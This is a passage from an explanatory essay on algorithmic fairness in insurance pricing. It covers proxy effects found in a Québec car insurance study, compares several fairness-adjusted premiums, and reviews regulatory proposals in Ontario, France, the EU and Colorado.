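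For each premium, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' premiums and between their loss ratios. They used 100 random subsamples for the loss ratios because a whole group yields only one ratio. A loss-ratio distance of 0.6 means roughly that claims, as a share of premiums, are 60 percentage points higher for one group than for the other.

| Premium | Distance between groups' premiums (Canadian dollars) | Distance between groups' loss ratios |
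|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 116.9 | 0.039 |
| Unaware | 62.7 | 0.282 |
| Aware | 49.9 | 0.343 |
| Hyperaware | 49.8 | 0.392 |
| Corrective | 0.9 | 0.604 |

Leaving out the credit score reduces the premium gap between the groups by about 54 dollars, while removing the proxy effects reduces it by only another 13. Most of the gap that remains after the score is omitted is therefore not a proxy effect, at least as Côté and colleagues define it. It arises because drivers with low scores more often have permitted characteristics, such as little driving experience, that are associated with more claims. A regulator who mainly wants the two groups to pay similar amounts would find the aware premium disappointing.

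The hyperaware premium serves its purpose even less well. Here it leaves almost exactly the same distance as the aware premium and a larger difference in loss ratios, although Côté and colleagues classify it as free of demographic disparities. Only the corrective premium, which uses S to set prices, nearly closes the gap.

In the data used in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026), leaving race out of the model also shrinks the gap between racial groups' average prices but does not eliminate it.

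Proxy effects are a concern in Québec because they fall unevenly. On average, low-score drivers would pay about 8 dollars a year more under the unaware premium than under the aware one, and high-score drivers about 5 dollars less. But Côté and colleagues find that if the rule only required insurers to omit the protected variable, a vulnerable minority could be overcharged by 15% to 30%, while most policyholders would get a modest rebate.

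To find out who these people are, they fitted a decision tree that sorts drivers by proxy vulnerability. The worst-affected segment, under 2% of the portfolio, consists of drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance. About 82% of them have low credit scores. Property insurance probably indicates home ownership, which is associated with credit, and driving experience is associated with age and perhaps financial difficulty. A map of the results shows high proxy vulnerability in Montréal-Nord, a district where 42% of residents are immigrants, though they didn't test whether immigrants themselves pay more.

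"Overpricing" here means charging more than the aware premium. In the worst-affected segment, the unaware premium averages 536 dollars and the aware premium 468, so the proxy effect is about 68 dollars. But the segment's actual claims averaged 540 dollars, so an actuary who cares only about expected losses would say that the unaware premium is right and the aware premium is 72 dollars too low. The proxy effect is an overcharge only to someone who already accepts that insurers should not use people's other characteristics to charge them for the part of the cost linked to credit.

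Drivers with high scores in that segment have a complaint that depends less on this choice. They are in the same position as the S = 0 resident of town A. They pay an average of 63 dollars more than the aware premium because they resemble people with low scores, even though the model generally predicts lower costs for drivers with good credit than for otherwise similar drivers without it.

The study has several limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It did not analyse the insurer's own tariff. It used a version rebuilt from the available variables, rescaled and altered further for confidentiality, so the results don't show whether the insurer priced fairly. This adjusted price, with a distance of 102.4 dollars between the groups, stayed close to the best-estimate premium, as expected when using credit scores was legal. It was higher for low-score drivers, but by less than their risk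 alone would justify.

The split into high and low scores also discards information, since a driver just below the cutoff counts the same as one in serious financial difficulty. The insurer had everyone's score, whereas many insurers do not know their customers' race or religion. Côté and colleagues say that predicting the missing variable from names or census data helps but is no substitute for observing it. They also ignored the uncertainty in their estimates, which could be large in small segments where only about 6% of records show a claim. Finally, they assumed no selection bias and no unobserved confounders (factors that influence both the variables in the model and the losses).

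### Who decides what causes a loss?

The assumption about hidden factors leaves the aware premium open to a serious objection. The premium removes the influence of S and attributes the remaining differences to the permitted variables, but people can reasonably disagree about whether that attribution is right. Suppose the extra 100 euros in town A came from residents' low incomes rather than from its roads, and the insurer had no record of income. The aware premium would still be 350 euros in town A and 250 in town B, but town would now be partly a proxy for income. If low income were more common among people with S = 1, the remaining gap between the groups would be hard to defend as causal.

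Paths that run through S raise a different difficulty. If women have fewer accidents because they drive fewer miles, a model that includes mileage will give them lower premiums on average. Someone has to decide whether that difference is a legitimate effect of mileage or an effect of sex that the law should neutralise, and claims data cannot settle that question.

Côté and colleagues come closest to a reply when they compare causal reasoning with ordinary actuarial judgment. They draw a diagram in which the model of a car directly affects claim costs, while credit history is related to costs only through income, which the insurer cannot see. To isolate the effect of the car, the insurer must control for income or credit history, and it has data only on credit history. They concede that some causal assumptions cannot be tested, but argue that a diagram makes them explicit and that actuaries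 already make many of them when choosing rating factors.

This is a good answer to an insurer that rejects all causal assumptions. But both sides in the American dispute over credit scores were already relying on such assumptions. If each side had drawn its causal diagram, regulators would have seen the disagreement more clearly, but they would still have had to choose between the two diagrams.

An insurer can also defend the aware premium on more modest grounds. The calculation doesn't require a diagram, because using the same weights for everyone is enough to stop a customer's characteristics from raising the price by revealing S. On this view, the insurer can charge 350 euros in town A without claiming to know why the town is expensive. But it can't then argue that the remaining 60-euro gap between the groups reflects real causes of loss, and it would need that argument if someone challenged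 the gap as indirect discrimination.

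## What regulators can and cannot require

Charpentier, Côté and colleagues (2024) advised Ontario's Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA) on these problems in an eleven-page letter, *Feedback on FSRA's "Proposed Automobile Insurance Rating and Underwriting Supervision Guidance"*. They wrote it in November 2024, when FSRA was consulting on guidance for car insurance pricing built around a list of "Fair Consumer Outcomes". The table combines their advice with Charpentier's other joint work. "Stated" marks what he and his co-authors say outright, and "implied" what follows from their results.

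| Possible requirement | His position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name the protected variables | Yes | Stated |
| Ban insurers from setting prices on them | Possible, but it rules out the corrective premium | Implied |
| Accept the omission of S as proof of compliance | No | Implied |
| Test for proxy effects in money terms | Yes | Stated |
| Set out the balance between competing aims | Yes | Stated |
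| Satisfy every fairness criterion at once | No, unless S has no link to risk | Stated |
| Let a metric decide who deserves protection | No | Stated |

Even specifying the protected variables takes work. Ontario's Human Rights Code lists more than a dozen grounds, including disability, creed and family status, while most insurance datasets contain only census averages for minority status. Charpentier and his co-authors therefore ask the regulator to define clearly which variables are protected.

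They also want a separate test for each aim. For solidarity, an insurer would compare the distribution of premiums across groups, including the average premium among the riskiest 5% of each. For actuarial fairness, it could draw 250 random subpopulations and compare loss ratios between groups. For proxy effects, it would compare its actual prices with prices based only on the causal effect of each variable, then look for segments where the difference falls on protected groups. *A Scalable toolbox* (2025), the working version of the Québec study, explains that money terms are preferable because standard fairness metrics come in abstract units, whereas actuaries need to see "dollars and people".

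Their proposed "Absence of Proxies" principle is badly worded. It would prevent "the use of variables that indirectly target protected groups", which an official could read as a ban on territory as a rating factor. Yet elsewhere in the letter they insist that no variable is a proxy in itself and that only its use in a model creates a proxy effect. Their results support this second position, so a rule based on them would limit the proxy effect without restricting the variable itself.

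### Who chooses between the aims?

FSRA warned in its draft that its fair outcomes "may come into conflict". Charpentier and colleagues replied that "may" should be "will". They thought the draft hid the conflict because its measures, such as deviations from actuarial rates and differences in loss ratios, all tested actuarial fairness. An insurer could therefore pass them all without regard for solidarity.

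Charpentier, Olivier Côté and Marie-Pier Côté generalised this point in a working paper for the Chaire PARI. According to the Institut Louis Bachelier's summary, *A three-pillar governance framework for fair insurance pricing* (2025), actuarial fairness can reinforce social and economic disparities, solidarity can make the market less efficient, and causality depends on assumptions that are sometimes impossible to verify. Since none of these aims can dominate without compromising the others, the three researchers want insurers and regulators to treat fairness as an explicit objective. Charpentier returned to the conflict as sole author in *Governing Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (September 2026), whose subtitle calls it a "trilemma" of actuarial adequacy, solidarity and causal legitimacy.

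An American example shows why stating the aim matters. At a June 2026 workshop described in *When algorithms set your premium* (Huang, 2026), Philip Barlow of the District of Columbia's insurance department said his office had wanted to ban credit scores but became less sure after it obtained insurers' claims data and found that the claims matched the premiums. That evidence shows that the premiums were actuarially fair, but not whether the scores also stand in for race or whether people with poor credit should bear the whole cost. A regulator therefore can't decide how much weight to give the evidence until it has chosen an aim.

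Insurers would lose lower-cost customers to rivals if they chose solidarity by themselves. Charpentier and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect that choice without a mandate. They suggest that regulators require a minimum relative reduction in unfairness, measured against the model that predicts losses best.

Regulators would need to choose the baseline carefully. If the baseline is the best predictive model and that model includes S, an insurer could meet a modest target simply by deleting S. In the Québec data, omitting the credit score cut the distance between the two groups' premiums by about 46%, so an insurer could have met a required reduction of 40% without removing any proxy effects.

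Staff at ACPR, the French banking and insurance supervisor, accept much of the diagnosis but divide responsibility differently. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a July discussion paper, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) call the practice of excluding sensitive variables "largely obsolete" because AI models can reconstruct the missing information. They also accept that the main fairness metrics conflict, and want firms to make their choice explicit. But they leave that choice largely to each firm, which would document its objectives and adapt its methods to the context. The paper does not express an official ACPR position.

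Charpentier's point about competition is a good objection to this approach, because documentation would expose an insurer's choice to scrutiny but would not stop a rival from undercutting an insurer that chose solidarity. The banks and insurers that attended the ACPR's workshops in 2025 also wanted the authorities to clarify how the existing rules apply.

Some critics dispute that equal premiums are more egalitarian than risk-based ones. *Premium Justice*, an American law review article, compares what people gain from insurance instead of what they pay, and argues that risk-based premiums spread those gains more equally. If one person expects losses of 400 euros and another expects 200, a common price of 300 charges the first 100 euros less than their expected losses and the second 100 euros more. Charging each person their own expected losses removes that difference. The argument works if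 the comparison starts when people buy insurance. It is less convincing when the higher risk comes from a disability or from poverty, because that person was already worse off and the common price partly made up for it.

### Fair within one insurer, unfair across the market

An insurer that has chosen an aim still has to decide whom to compare. It sees only its own customers, who are not a random sample of the public. In *Selection bias in insurance* (2024), Côté, Côté and Charpentier describe portfolios as "potentially biased subsets of the full insured population" and argue that a price can be fair within one portfolio without being fair across the market.

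The two towns from the previous section illustrate the problem. Suppose one insurer sells only in town A and charges everyone 380 euros, while another sells only in town B and charges everyone 220. Each satisfies demographic parity exactly, since neither varies its price. But 80% of the people with S = 1 live in town A. Across the market, people with S = 1 pay 348 euros on average and people with S = 0 pay 252. The unaware premium produced the same 96-euro gap, because the prices in each town were the same.

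The aware premium fails in the same way if each insurer calculates it from its own customers. The insurer in town A would weight the two groups' costs, 400 and 300 euros, by its own mix of 80% and 20%. It would get 380 euros, which includes the proxy effect, instead of the market-wide 350.

Côté, Côté and Charpentier took up the question of when insurers can recover such a price in *Recoverability of market-wide fair insurance premiums under selection bias*, which the SCOR Foundation lists among its project's papers for July 2026. For the aware premium, the formula itself suggests what an insurer would need. It must know each protected group's share of the market, which a regulator could publish. Its loss estimates must also hold for people who are not its customers:

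E[Y | X = x, S = s, customer] = E[Y | X = x, S = s]

This second condition fails if people with the same recorded characteristics choose insurers for reasons connected with their risk. Suppose the insurer in town A attracts unusually careful drivers with S = 1, who cost 360 euros instead of 400. It would calculate an aware premium of 330 euros and could not detect the error from its own data. The pricing blog Burning Cost (2026) reports that the 2024 paper covers both problems, an unrepresentative mix of customers in the portfolio and unusual customers within each segment. An insurer also needs some customers of every relevant kind. The insurer in town A has no claims from town B, so it cannot calculate a premium for drivers there.

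A price that is correct for the whole market can still make an individual insurer lose money. If the company in town A charged 350 euros, it would lose 30 euros per customer, because its actual customers cost 380 on average. The company in town B would charge 250 and gain 30 per customer. The market as a whole would break even, but the first company would stay solvent only with a transfer from the second.

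A regulator therefore can't just order each insurer to charge the market-wide fair price. It would also need a way to move money between insurers. Nothing in FSRA's draft goes that far, although Charpentier and colleagues mention "collective risk-sharing mechanisms" as one route to solidarity. Ireland's private health insurance works roughly like this. Insurers there charge uniform premiums within each plan, and Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) note in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* that fairness across the market may suffer if the accompanying risk equalisation scheme fails.

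### Testing for bias without the protected data

All these tests require data on who belongs to which protected group. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Insurance pricing discrimination causality and fairness* (2023) notes that to correct for hidden discrimination, an insurer has to collect information that may be used to discriminate, and that collecting it is itself a privacy concern. Charpentier has no general solution. In the Québec study, he and his co-authors chose a variable that the insurer already held. In the Ontario letter, they ask the regulator to say whether insurers should collect the data, predict it or obtain it from a third party.

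Insurers' own choices, as well as privacy law, can prevent them from checking for proxy effects. According to Boonen and colleagues, the European ban on sex-based prices has led many insurers to stop recording customers' sex, although the law did not require this. The European Commission's guidelines expressly allow insurers to collect the information, and EU data protection law does not place sex among its specially restricted categories, which include race, religion and health. Without this information, some European insurers cannot check for proxy effects that they could lawfully measure.

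The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly eases the limits on using restricted categories of data. As adopted, it lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not in car and home insurance, the subject of most of the pricing studies above. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and postponing the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

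A 2021 Colorado statute bars insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate against protected groups. In 2023 the state's insurance division drafted a testing rule that had life insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. This spares applicants from stating their race, but errors in the estimates distort the result. Suppose two groups of equal size pay average premiums that differ by 100 euros, and the method assigns 80% of each group correctly. If the errors are unrelated to price, the measured gap is only 60 euros, because each estimated group includes a fifth of the other group's members. In practice the errors probably are related to price, since address affects both, and the measured gap could then be too large or too small. According to Huang, the statistician Giles Hooker and his co-authors found that this kind of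 estimation introduces its own bias.

A faulty test can do more harm than no test, because it gives an insurer official reassurance. Huang describes a comparison of 34 car insurers in Illinois in which standard audit methods flagged none for proxy discrimination. Corrected methods found a statistically significant effect at all 34, and at 16 the effect exceeded the threshold for substantive discrimination. A regulator that requires testing therefore also has to specify the method. Charpentier and colleagues see a choice between self-reporting, which is flexible but inconsistent, and outside audits, which are more uniform but whose costs insurers would probably pass on to customers.

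Some laws deliberately withhold information from insurers. Under Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, many convictions become "spent" after a set period, and people no longer have to disclose them when they buy insurance. Charpentier examined this kind of rule with the actuarial consultant David Schraub in *Criminal Records, the Right to be Forgotten, and Inclusive Insurance* (February 2026), another product of the SCOR Foundation project. The rule is a form of solidarity because, if people with old convictions do cost more to insure, everyone shares the extra cost.

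Withholding the record doesn't guarantee that outcome. *The Right to be Forgotten* (2025), a briefing from Unlock, a charity for people with criminal records, points out that news archives and search engines can keep spent convictions visible indefinitely. A pricing model could also capture part of a conviction's effect through permitted variables, such as a gap in someone's employment history. Checking for this would require matching premiums to spent convictions. A public body could do the matching and release only group averages, so that insurers wouldn't see individual records, but it would still have to maintain a list of those convictions.

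### Equal prices and unequal markups

Charpentier's five premiums leave out the insurer's markup, which may depend partly on how likely each customer is to leave. *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026) models both costs and markups using two French car insurance datasets, with gender as the protected variable. It finds that policies that equalise prices between men and women widen the gap in their markups.

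Part of that finding follows from arithmetic. Suppose insuring a man costs 300 euros and insuring a woman costs 200, and the insurer adds a markup of 30 euros to each. Men pay 330 euros and women pay 230. With equal numbers of men and women, a common price of 280 euros brings in the same total, but the insurer loses 20 euros on each man and earns 80 on each woman. Removing the 100-euro gap in prices therefore creates a 100-euro gap in markups. The loss ratios in the Québec study followed the same pattern.

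Huang explains that an insurer can charge a lower-risk group a higher markup if that group is also less likely to shop around. A fairness rule that applied only to the cost model would not prevent this.

The study supports Charpentier's claim that the aims conflict, and it strengthens the case for testing the price customers pay. The Ontario letter already recommends this, since its tests use commercial rates. But the result poses a problem for his proposal to make equal premiums a separate principle, because a regulator that adopted it would have to defend larger profits on one group than on another, which FSRA's draft was meant to prevent. Charpentier and colleagues also warn that if a vulnerable group already has a high loss ratio, cutting its premiums could cause losses and make cover harder to obtain.

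Other remedies also have drawbacks. In the French data, "accountability" constraints narrowed the gap in markups but reduced profits. The effects of banning price optimisation, which means adjusting prices to customers' willingness to pay, depended on the market. Two datasets from one country can't show which pattern would hold elsewhere.

### Explanations and public challenge

Regulators can also require insurers to explain their prices, but many of the usual tools are unreliable. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a model's average prediction changes as one variable changes. To draw it, the software also feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years of driving experience. Huang reports that Hooker showed how an insurer could alter a discriminatory model's output for these impossible customers until the plot showed no sign of discrimination,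 without changing any real customer's price. Charpentier and colleagues recommend models that people can understand directly, so that regulators do not have to rely on such tools.

Barry and Charpentier's deeper worry is that personalised explanations, even if accurate, could make public challenges by protected groups less likely. They argue that these groups win recognition through public debate. One driver may learn that her price reflects her address and short driving record, while her neighbour learns that his reflects his car and his job. Neither finds out that most people in their district pay more. Barry and Charpentier ask whether insurers should go back to the old pricing tables, whose factors were all explicit and known in advance.

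Barry and Charpentier's argument is plausible, but they offer it as a possibility and do not test whether individual explanations discourage collective action. Consumer groups could gather many such explanations and look for patterns. The proposal also fits poorly with the Ontario letter, in which Charpentier and his other co-authors suggest that insurers might answer complaints with individual measures of fairness instead of population-wide ones. An insurer could supply both, but only published results by district or occupation would address Barry and Charpentier's concern. The plaintiffs in Test-Achats could object to a published law, but the public has no comparable text to challenge when a proxy effect is spread across 16 permitted variables.
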